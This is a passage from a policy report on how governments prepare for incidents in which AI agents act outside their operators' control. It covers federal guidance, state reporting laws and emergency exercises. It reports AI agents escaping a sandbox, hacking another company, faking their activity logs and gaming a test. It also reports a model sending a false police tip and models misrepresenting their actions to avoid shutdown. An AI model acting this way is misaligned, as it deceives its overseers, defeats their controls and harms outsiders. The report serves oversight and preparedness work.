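A press release about the guidance (NSA, 2026) makes the boundary less clear by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company could take this to exclude an escape that affected nobody else, even though the guidance counts such an escape as a control incident. The guidance should take precedence, but a busy executive is more likely to read the press release.

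### Who the guidance is for and what it asks

The intended readers are mainly organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, which in practice means a small number of AI companies. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents. The NSA goes further and strongly encourages every organisation using AI to adopt them, especially people who protect military and national security systems. Hospitals, emergency managers and state governments are not the primary audience in either case.

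The guidance is entirely voluntary, but Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the environments where companies test AI models. Voluntary standards can gain some force later, because insurers, customers and courts may ask why a company ignored them. That would take time and an incident serious enough for somebody to sue or file an insurance claim.

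NIST, NSA and CISA arrange the ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Besides taking technical measures, companies should run drills for control incidents, work with independent auditors, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems. During an incident, they should preserve evidence of what the agents did. Afterwards, they should find the root cause and strengthen their controls before letting the agents resume work. Johnson adds that senior executives should help decide whether to pause or restart a project, and should know the risks when they do.

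In the last stage, companies should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government, and share information publicly. Hoefer reports that channels exist for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about near-misses as well as incidents. He thinks near-misses are especially valuable because a collection of them can show which controls repeatedly come close to failing. The collection would also give officials the running total that nobody was keeping before July.

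Companies can only report incidents they have detected, however. In another case, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this only in late September and told the police in early October. A rule requiring immediate reporting would have shortened the delay of more than two months by about a week. Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when, which gives companies a reason to be less candid.

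All ten practices are tasks for the organisation running the agents. A company that followed them perfectly would call the government during an emergency and have good evidence to share. A government response plan would need to specify what the official who takes the call should do next.

### Plans, registers and exercises since July

None of the American measures described above clearly adds autonomous AI to a national response plan, a risk register or a government exercise. Both the drills in the October guidance and the December deadlines are for companies.

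The closest thing to a plan is guidance that CISA gave its staff in November. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*, the guidance sets out what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. It covers threats to computers and infrastructure in general, so it is unclear whether a runaway agent would count as such a threat.

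NIST intends to revise some of the underlying documents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists future work that includes updating its cyber incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. These are sensible first steps towards a plan, but NIST's guidelines help organisations handle incidents and do not put any federal office in charge of a national emergency.

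The American measures do not show whether Britain or the European Union has changed its arrangements since July. In Britain, evidence of a change would be an entry in the published risk register for AI systems acting outside their operators' control. In the EU, it might be an exercise simulating an emergency with no human attacker.

### What the incident caused

Some of the White House's work on AI in the autumn had started before the July incident, so the incident does not explain all of it. NIST held its workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May 2026, as directed by the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The workshop had more than 400 participants and covered attacks on AI systems, misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions. Other federal guidance on AI agents appeared in May, and California and New York had already passed their reporting laws. Officials also had Anthropic's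 restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April to consider.

Much else happened between July and October. Google, Meta and Anthropic disclosed escapes of their own. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), an article from the campaign group ControlAI, reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, the most dangerous rating in its own safety framework, in one of its models. The announcement would have worried security officials even if every agent had obeyed its instructions. Senators held their hearing, and researchers resigned or signed open letters. Trump's task force was meant to deal with security risks, but also to preserve America's competitive position in AI, an aim unrelated to any incident.

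The incident by itself explains only one measure, the July monitoring. The case that it also shaped the October guidance is fairly strong, and the best evidence is the guidance's subject. The May workshop dealt with all kinds of AI incidents, whereas the guidance concentrates on agents that act without instruction and on training and evaluation, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. The summer's escapes are the obvious reason for this narrower focus. The earlier work helps explain how three agencies could agree on a text within three months. This is largely what Kingdon would expect when an event occurs after specialists have already been discussing the problem.

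The July incident and the later escapes both contributed, however, and some guidance might have appeared without any of them. NIST's list of future work from the workshop includes new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. Without the escapes, such guidance would probably have come later and focused less on agents acting on their own.

The incident's link to the Accord and the task force is weaker. Both came more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, by which time any of the other events could have contributed, and both deal with AI much more broadly. The December deadlines put the Accord into practice, so their connection to the incident is no stronger than the Accord's. The order renaming AI has no obvious connection to the incident.

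The demand for immediate disclosure is harder to explain, because it followed Anthropic's visa applications, which were trivial beside an attack by 700 agents on another company. One possible explanation is the threshold model of attention, in which July and the other summer incidents supplied most of the concern and the visa applications merely took it past the point at which officials act. A simpler explanation is that the Super Intelligence Force did not exist in July, so October was the first time an AI company's disclosure reached a body set up to deal with it. Officials may also have reacted more strongly because this time the agent had used a federal department's website. How the Force handles the next escape that affects only a private company should help to show which explanation is right.

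## How AI incidents are hidden, relabelled or dismissed

When an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the cause suggests who should act. A minister can leave the problem to engineers if a server was badly configured, but has reason to write an emergency plan if the agent found its own way out and hid what it was doing. People with something to gain or lose therefore argue over the cause, though only if the incident is reported.

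### Stories about causes

The political scientist Deborah Stone called these explanations causal stories in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), and sorted them by whether somebody meant to act and whether that person meant the result. An earthquake is an accident because nobody meant to act or meant the result. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives cigarette makers who kept selling after seeing evidence of harm as an example of an intentional cause. A cause is inadvertent if somebody meant to act but didn't want the result, which covers carelessness and well-meant policies that go wrong. Mechanical causes are things without wills, such as machines, that people have built or trained to produce a particular result.

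The chapter also describes the false missile alert that terrified people in Hawaii in 2018. Human error caused the alert, but officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. Blaming the error leads to retraining or dismissing a worker, while blaming the flaw leads to redesigning the system.

A mechanical cause produces the results its makers wanted. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not, so they only resemble a mechanical cause in that people trained them. Their behaviour could also be seen as inadvertence by OpenAI, or as the failure of a system too complex for anyone to control. Stone thought complex-system explanations had little political use, because they give people nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to start repairs. *The complex interplay of causal narratives in public policy and political discourse* (Hwang, 2024) likewise observes that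 simple stories about blame still sway political debate.

These arguments are partly about power. Stone, quoted by Warnement, calls them "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility". The accepted story also makes some people the natural "fixers". If officials decide that an escape was an obscure technical fault, for example, they will probably turn to the company that built the agent, because few others understand it.

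### Four accounts of the July incident

People have described the July incident in at least four ways, and each would send it to a different office.

| Account | What went wrong | Who would handle it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security lapse | The test environment had a way out | Company security teams, with advice from NIST and CISA | Patches and stricter isolation |
| Negligence | OpenAI took too little care | Civil courts, and legislators who write liability law | Compensation, and more caution in future |
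| Crime | Somebody entered computers without permission | Police, the FBI and prosecutors | Investigation and punishment |
| Loss of control | Agents did what nobody had told them to do | No single office | Closer monitoring, and a plan for stopping agents |

Heidy Khlaaf's remark that such test environments are notoriously insecure supports the security explanation. She told Booth that OpenAI had let its agents connect to a service for downloading software, so the environment was never truly sealed. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service. OpenAI could not have patched the flaw, but it could have removed the connection, just as nuclear plants often cut important systems off from the internet altogether.

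But her point can lead to opposite conclusions. An official might decide that the escape was a routine failure with a routine fix. A lawyer might argue that OpenAI knew such environments leaked and ran the test anyway, which sounds like negligence. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented", which suggests an accident nobody could have foreseen.

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the September hearing on rogue AI, preferred the negligence account. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said, according to Liu. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing negligence and product liability law might already apply. He urged them to consider strict liability when an agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, meaning the company would pay even if it had been careful. The July incident probably caused none of these,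 so strict liability might not have covered it.

Hugging Face treated the break-in as a crime from the start and reported it to the police. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, still called it a crime after OpenAI admitted its part. But Ohm pointed out that criminal laws traditionally require proof of human intent. A prosecutor could conclude that no person intended the attack and close the case, and possibly no one else would investigate.

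On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked for a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Even if the group won, the order would forbid something OpenAI had not meant to happen, so it would help mainly by giving the company another reason to spend money on containment.

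Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a loss of control and told the senators, "These are our warning shots." He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development, stronger monitoring, and keeping models' reasoning readable by humans. These measures are sensible, but they are mostly work for AI companies, and none of them covers what officials should do during an escape. Even if everyone accepted his account, the one most favourable to emergency planning, somebody would still have to ask for an emergency plan.

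The four accounts are compatible, and an official could reasonably act on all of them. But if one office takes the case, the others may assume it has dealt with the whole problem. The federal guidance of October 2026 reduces this risk by allowing an event to count as both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. However, the company that ran the agents has an interest in how the event is classified, and it will usually be the first to classify it.

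### Incidents that nobody reports

An OpenAI employee told Booth that the July incident felt like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The employee said the company always tried to patch the holes but could not anticipate everything a creative AI might do. The earlier incidents could not act as focusing events because no reporter or legislator knew about them. Liu reports that Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat at the hearing, worried that policymakers don't know the scale of the problem because many incidents may never become public.

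Some incidents stay hidden because the company misses them. According to the employee, OpenAI carefully monitored agents working on Codex, its coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Some models being tested for dangerous abilities may therefore have had less supervision than those doing ordinary work. Anthropic disclosed in April that it learned its Mythos model had escaped when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from it. The model had instructions to send a message if it escaped, but an agent trying to cheat would have had reason to keep quiet.

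Engineers may also notice an escape and record it as an ordinary software bug. A company may understand what happened but decide not to publish it. No law obliged OpenAI to disclose the July incident. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that the final version was weaker after lobbying by OpenAI and others. He is not a neutral source, but he was well placed to see what changed.

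Companies can have legitimate reasons not to disclose AI incidents. Details of an unpatched flaw could help hackers, and too many trivial reports could make the serious ones harder to notice. Companies may also fear that disclosure will make them look worse than their rivals. Suppose one company has 20 AI escapes in a year and publishes 15, while another has 50 and publishes 5. Someone who saw only the published figures would think the first company three times as dangerous, although the second had two and a half times as many escapes.

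When disclosure is voluntary, the public is most likely to hear about escapes that have an outside victim, as in July. A company can much more easily keep quiet about an escape that never leaves its own network. Emergency planners would most like to hear about this second kind, because it would give them time to prepare before an agent reached anyone else.

### Keeping a known problem off the agenda

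Even after people know about an incident, opponents of action can try to keep the problem from getting official attention. The political scientists Roger Cobb and Marc Howard Ross called this agenda denial in a 1997 book. Ignoring the problem or denying that it exists takes the least effort. If that fails, opponents can attack the people who raised it, redefine it as something harmless, or set up a committee that looks like a response. Threatening the people who raised it takes more effort, so opponents usually save that for later.

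McCright and Dunlap, in *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem* (2000), found that between 1990 and 1997 the American conservative movement challenged concern about climate change by claiming that the evidence was weak, that warming might be beneficial, and that the proposed policies would do more harm than good. People make similar claims about AI incidents: that the tests are artificial, that models good at hacking will help defenders, and that restraint would hand the lead to China.

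The resemblance doesn't make the claims about AI false. Climate scientists in the 1990s had temperature records that anyone could check, while much of the evidence about AI agents comes from a few companies. "Agenda denial" is also a loaded term, because someone who sincerely thinks a danger is small will often behave like someone who wants to hide it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they support better incident reporting. Sincere sceptics should expect the reports to show little, so they have no reason to fear them.

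Governments and their critics also try to use a crisis for their own purposes. *Crisis exploitation* (Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, 2009) compares 15 such cases. People may present a crisis as an unfortunate event that needs no change in policy, as a threat to arrangements worth defending, or as proof that those arrangements have failed. OpenAI's defenders could say the system worked because engineers stopped the July attack, while its critics could say that only luck limited the damage. The paper describes two simultaneous contests, one over whether leaders keep their positions and one over whether policy changes. A government could win the first by dismissing an official or blaming a company, without changing its emergency arrangements.

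### Restraint and the race with China

At the September hearing, the main objection to restraining AI was that China might not do the same. Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". The worry is serious because a country that slowed down alone could lose military and economic power and still face the danger from someone else's AI agents.

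Liu reports that Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which severely restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its economy. Those restrictions are a good reason to think that China's leaders also want control over AI agents. They don't show that the leaders would slow the training of more capable models, since they could try to supervise agents strictly while building better ones.

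The objection is much weaker when applied to emergency planning. Ernst wanted to strengthen safeguards while development continued. Deciding who answers the phone when an agent escapes would not delay any training run, and an American hospital could need help whatever China does. A few preparedness measures could affect the race, such as a power to disconnect data centres or a duty to share details of a new model's weaknesses. Officials could limit the power to emergencies and keep the details secret, though secrecy would somewhat reduce public scrutiny.

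### Regulatory capture and the president's position

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

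Regulatory capture means an industry gains influence over the rules meant to restrain it and turns them to its advantage. Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is plausible on its face. Anthropic can afford resident evaluators and a three-month wait, but a small company trying to catch up might run out of money. Anthropic's warnings also advertise how powerful its products are.

But Amodei could benefit from the rules and still be right about the danger. METR, which does not sell AI models, documented what happened in July. Companies can also capture rules by weakening them, as Bores says happened in New York. A list of emergency contacts would give Anthropic little advantage over its rivals. The greater worry for preparedness is who defines an incident, because the October guidance lets each company decide which of its agents' actions are "significant".

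President Trump's public position shifted during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026), but three weeks later he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

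These statements conflict less than they seem to, because a person can dismiss human extinction and still want protection from agents that break into computers. An emergency plan fits Trump's November position fairly well, since it manages a danger without regulating anyone. But his earlier remark calling a related fear a hoax may still make civil servants hesitate to put loss of control in a planning document.

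### Proven threats

Emergency planners never have enough staff, so a sceptic could argue that they should deal with threats already doing harm. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos gave the senators some evidence for this view, though he was not arguing against planning for rogue agents. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette said that AI was making attacks on such systems faster and easier, not necessarily inventing new ones. Many small and medium-sized American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, so helping them might prevent more harm this year than any plan for runaway agents.

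Whether the sceptic is right depends on how likely the unproven threat is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI emergency would cost $50 billion, a plan would reduce the damage by 5%, and the planning team costs $1 million a year. The plan would save an average of $25 million a year if the annual chance of an emergency were 1%, but only $250,000 if it were one in 10,000. It would save more than it costs if the chance were above one in 2,500. Nobody knows the real probability, but a sceptic would have to be quite confident that it was low to rule out even a small team.

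Some preparation would help against both criminals and runaway AI agents. Gaudette asked for a clearer federal point of contact for utilities under attack, which a utility would need whichever of the two was guessing its passwords.

### How state AI bills became partisan

Any plan that needs money or a new law will need votes, probably from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied whether American state legislators could cooperate on AI between 2019 and 2022. The researchers surveyed legislators and traced debates over laws regulating particular uses of AI.

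| Law | Main concern in the debate | Main requirement | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias, then transparency | Open the software's documents to the public | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI in job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Tell applicants and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the same law | Racial bias | Report the race of applicants and those hired | A small group of Republicans opposed it |
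| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several social and ethical concerns | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Republicans split |

Colorado's 2022 law won more Republican support than its 2021 law, so AI did not simply become more partisan each year. Legislators tended to split along party lines when a bill touched an existing dispute, especially over race, or placed heavier duties on business. They cooperated more easily on problems that seemed new, such as software whose workings nobody could inspect. The sponsor of Idaho's bill got it passed after dropping a requirement that the software be free of bias and focusing on transparency.

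Who took part also mattered. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, while none testified on insurance pricing. In Idaho the bail industry backed regulation because the software threatened its business. Insurers or banks that expect to pay for damage caused by AI agents might likewise support an emergency plan. Republican legislators in the survey gave companies' views much more weight than Democrats did.

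The survey found that about 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. But support for increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI was about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats. This is discouraging for preparedness, which depends on trained officials. But only 129 of the 7,355 legislators contacted took part, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. Jacobson and colleagues also examined only laws that passed, so they could not see bills that party conflict had blocked. They think there are now fewer opportunities for cooperation, as lobbying has become better organised and proposals more demanding.

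Loss of control still has some of the features that helped those early bills. It is a new problem, and neither party is closely identified with it. Hawley and Kim, who led the September hearing, belong to opposite parties. The disagreement over China did not follow party lines either, since Peters shared Ernst's worry and Gallego did not. Advocates might keep the issue nonpartisan by presenting an AI emergency plan as disaster management rather than as a way to control technology companies.

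Vague language also helped the early bills attract votes, but Jacobson and colleagues warn that it can make a law harder to carry out. Legislators from both parties might vote for "readiness for emerging technology risks" without agreeing on whether it covers a runaway agent, who can order a data centre to disconnect one, or who pays. Those questions are the most likely to divide them, and the official who has to write the plan would need the answers.

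## Reports, statutes and exercises as substitutes for an event

An official writing an emergency plan for runaway AI agents needs to know what counts as an emergency and which office is in charge. An event rarely settles either question, because people can argue for months about what happened and whose job it was to prevent it. A report, law or exercise can settle both in advance, but it is less likely to make officials act quickly, because they can put off responding to a report but not to a power cut.

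### Three official reports

In 2022 Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next 30 years. The bill behind this law, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), dates from June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. No AI event can explain the law, though a pandemic that had killed a million Americans probably helped. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* notes that the law had support from both parties. It defines an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously harm civilisation or set it back.

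The department asked a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit that does much of its work for the US government, to carry out the assessment. RAND (2024) covers the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Much of the AI chapter is about how AI could make other disasters worse, but it also discusses the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to loss of control. An official assessment of catastrophic risk therefore included AI almost two years before the July incident.

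The law also called for adding material on protecting civilians in a catastrophe to federal response plans, and for an exercise to test that addition. No public information suggests that the addition or the exercise has covered a runaway AI agent. The assessment came out around the time of the 2024 presidential election, and new leaders took over both agencies a few months later.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which scientists write for governments, grew out of the Bletchley summit of 2023. Its main effect on preparedness has been to give people a shared vocabulary. In May, Gruetzemacher (2026) published a framework for handling loss-of-control incidents, using the definition in the report's 2026 edition, which is that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The July incident arguably falls short of this, because people could still stop the agents. Gruetzemacher found extensive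 research on preventing such failures and very little on what to do once one has begun. His framework covers how to contain the system and neutralise the threat, as well as the institutions and infrastructure that would limit the damage. It is a useful proposal to have ready, but no official has to act on it.

California's 2025 report on frontier AI (the most advanced models) changed the law within months. Senator Scott Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature. In July 2025 he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was turning it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, based on the report's "trust, but verify" approach. Under this approach, as Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies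 check their claims.

The California report had an advantage over RAND's assessment because Governor Newsom had asked for it and Wiener had a bill that could include its recommendations. Newsom would have found it hard to object to ideas from his own advisers.

### What counts as an incident

In its findings, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names loss of control as a possible source of catastrophe. It adds that prompt reports allow the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Developers of frontier models must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with wildfires and earthquakes. The law recognises four kinds:

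1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

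A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few specified acts by the model, such as evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Three of the four kinds therefore require actual harm. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The small firm's runaway agent would not count, because it injured nobody and it defied a customer rather than deceiving the developer, as the fourth kind requires. If an agent copied itself to a thousand rented servers and then did nothing, the developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer and shown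 an increased risk of catastrophe.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July incident

The July attack injured no one, so only the fourth kind could apply. In late July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined each part of it and concluded that a duty to report was "far from clear". The table lists the main arguments.

| Part of the definition | Why the July incident might meet it | Why it might not |
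|---|---|---|
| Deceiving the developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents got past restrictions and used stolen answers to pass a test | They may only have used every available means, without hiding anything |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking on set tasks | It was still an evaluation of dangerous abilities |
| Showing a materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents that can hack by themselves could do more harm | So could most improved models, and the July damage was very far from 50 deaths |

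On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency services office told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month, METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, so the first part of the definition is now much easier to meet. The second part is probably met too. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to tests designed to elicit the deception itself.

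The third part is still a serious obstacle, and it is a strange condition for a reporting law because a company must conclude that an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe before it has to send officials the information they would need to judge that risk. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of loss of control even when nobody is harmed, along with other unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards. They think broader rules are reasonable because the reports are so short. A company has to give only the date, its reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

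Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, the public might not have found out. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the emergency office's yearly summaries, which begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals. Officials may pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Such reporting laws can therefore give officials an indicator to watch, but they can't by themselves produce a focusing event. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it also means that very few people may see an alarming report.

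### What the incident did for the law

The July incident put SB 53 back on California's agenda. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that OpenAI asked the state on 21 August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The company had not supported the bill until Newsom signed it. Its proposal concerned conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not an escape that stayed inside OpenAI's network.

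At an oversight hearing on 27 October, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of AI bills in the next session. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) also reports that Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop safety recommendations. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

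Without the incident, the definition might have stayed as it was for years. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review some definitions annually, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers, and the definition of an incident is not one of them. But the incident would probably have had less effect in Sacramento without SB 53. Because the law existed, legislators could call in a named official and ask why it had not worked, and they had a specific text to amend.

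### Offices, money and telephone numbers

SB 53 also suddenly makes California's emergency services office an important governing body for frontier AI, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The office has gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, one of Ziosi's co-authors, now works there. But the law only requires the office to receive and review reports and to summarise them each year. It does not require the office to write a response plan.

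New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois use the same definition of an incident. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that late changes replaced much of the act's original text with text from California's law but kept several of New York's own provisions. The table compares California's law with the text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

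| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
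| Money for the work | None in the law itself | Fees on the largest developers |
| Company contacts | No named person | Three named people |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date of New York's law, which therefore could not have applied in July in any case. The law goes further than California's on the fourth and fifth steps of the scale, because it creates an office and a way to fund it. The three contacts come close to the emergency list that a response plan would need, but their job is to answer questions about the law, and nothing obliges them to answer calls at night. The new office is part of a financial regulator that has no duty to handle emergencies. New York's legislators also shortened California's sentence about the purpose of reporting, keeping the mention of monitoring but removing the mention of response.

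California's emergency office may also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, including one set out in a guidance document. A company that chose this route and then ignored the standard would be breaking state law. This could give legal force to voluntary federal guidance such as the October practices, if the office judged them strict enough. But the standard would bind only companies that opted in, and few would volunteer for a stricter one.

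In Europe, companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks they must assess. It also commits them to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days, even if no one has died. That rule fits the July incident much better than California's. The European Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until August 2026, so the incident did not test its enforcement.

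Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that SB 53, the European code and a federal bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal all mention loss of control, although policymakers have no shared understanding of what it concretely means. In the defence act for 2026, Congress created a Pentagon committee on the future of AI, including systems more advanced than any that exist today. This gives the US a named body with a duty to think ahead, which few governments have. However, the committee's subject is the armed forces' use of AI, so another body would have to do this work for hospitals and power companies.

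### Guidance from before the incident

On 1 May 2026, eleven weeks before Hugging Face announced the attack, six national cyber agencies published advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Two were American, CISA and the NSA, and the others were from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to "assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. For now, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks.

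Much of the advice concerns ordinary hacking, but some is about loss of control. In one example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have misrepresented their actions to avoid being shut down, and that agents may behave differently during a test.

The date shows that governments can put this danger into official guidance before an incident on the scale of July's, but not that they can do so without any incidents at all. Companies had been publicly reporting their models' misbehaviour for almost two years, and Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier, though the agencies had probably started writing the guidance before then.

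The May guidance also gives governments less to do than its timing might suggest. The agencies addressed it to organisations that build or use agents and told them to treat AI security as part of ordinary cybersecurity, which would leave existing cyber offices in charge. They did not define a loss-of-control incident or name anyone to handle one. In the text, "rogue agents" mostly means agents that an attacker has compromised. A definition of a control incident came only in October, after the summer's escapes.

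China had acted earlier, also without an AI disaster. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters. A national standards committee drafted a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. But the guide could deal mainly with data leaks and banned content, so it is weaker evidence of preparation for runaway agents than its title implies.

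### Exercises

An exercise forces officials to make decisions, whereas reading about a crisis does not. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed for Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the first round, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model for anyone to download, with few safeguards, so the government could no longer solve the problem by pressuring one company.

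The officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they should have been responding, and they wanted governments to agree beforehand on the point at which an AI incident becomes a crisis. They had no independent way to judge the model's risks, so they had to rely on its developer, which the state had funded and was reluctant to turn against. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings, which supports Chatham House's suggestion that officials should practise explaining a crisis.

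Some of these findings were built into the scenario. Players are bound to find it awkward if the organisers make the government a backer of the company at fault. The trouble over the threshold is more informative, because the officials could have settled it quickly and didn't. The trouble would probably be worse with a runaway agent, whose early actions might do no visible harm.

These exercises don't count as the sixth step for loss of control, because criminals were behind every attack. Members of the US Congress also practised for a human enemy in July. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on their exercise the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Officials may find such scenarios easier to accept because they already know who responds to criminals and foreign states.

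RAND's work is closer to the subject. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treated runaway AI as a matter for emergency planners a year before the July incident. It also recommended preventive measures, such as stronger safety cultures and systems designed to be secure from the start. RAND's separate "Day After AGI" series simulates a meeting of the president's most senior national security officials during an AI crisis (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most mental work). A research organisation can run such exercises without waiting for a government to become interested. But unless the people who would be in charge take part, even a good exercise may influence only its participants. The three European exercises, for example, reached at most 60 officials.

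### Staged demonstrations

Some people in AI safety would like to show officials the danger directly. When a company catches a model trying to copy itself, it normally stops the attempt, and outsiders hear only that something odd happened and engineers fixed it. They propose making the attempt appear successful to the model instead. Researchers would move it to a simulated network, invent replies to its messages and record what it tried to do next. If it then tried to rent servers, hide its tracks and look for weapons, the recording would be far more alarming than a note about a failed copy.

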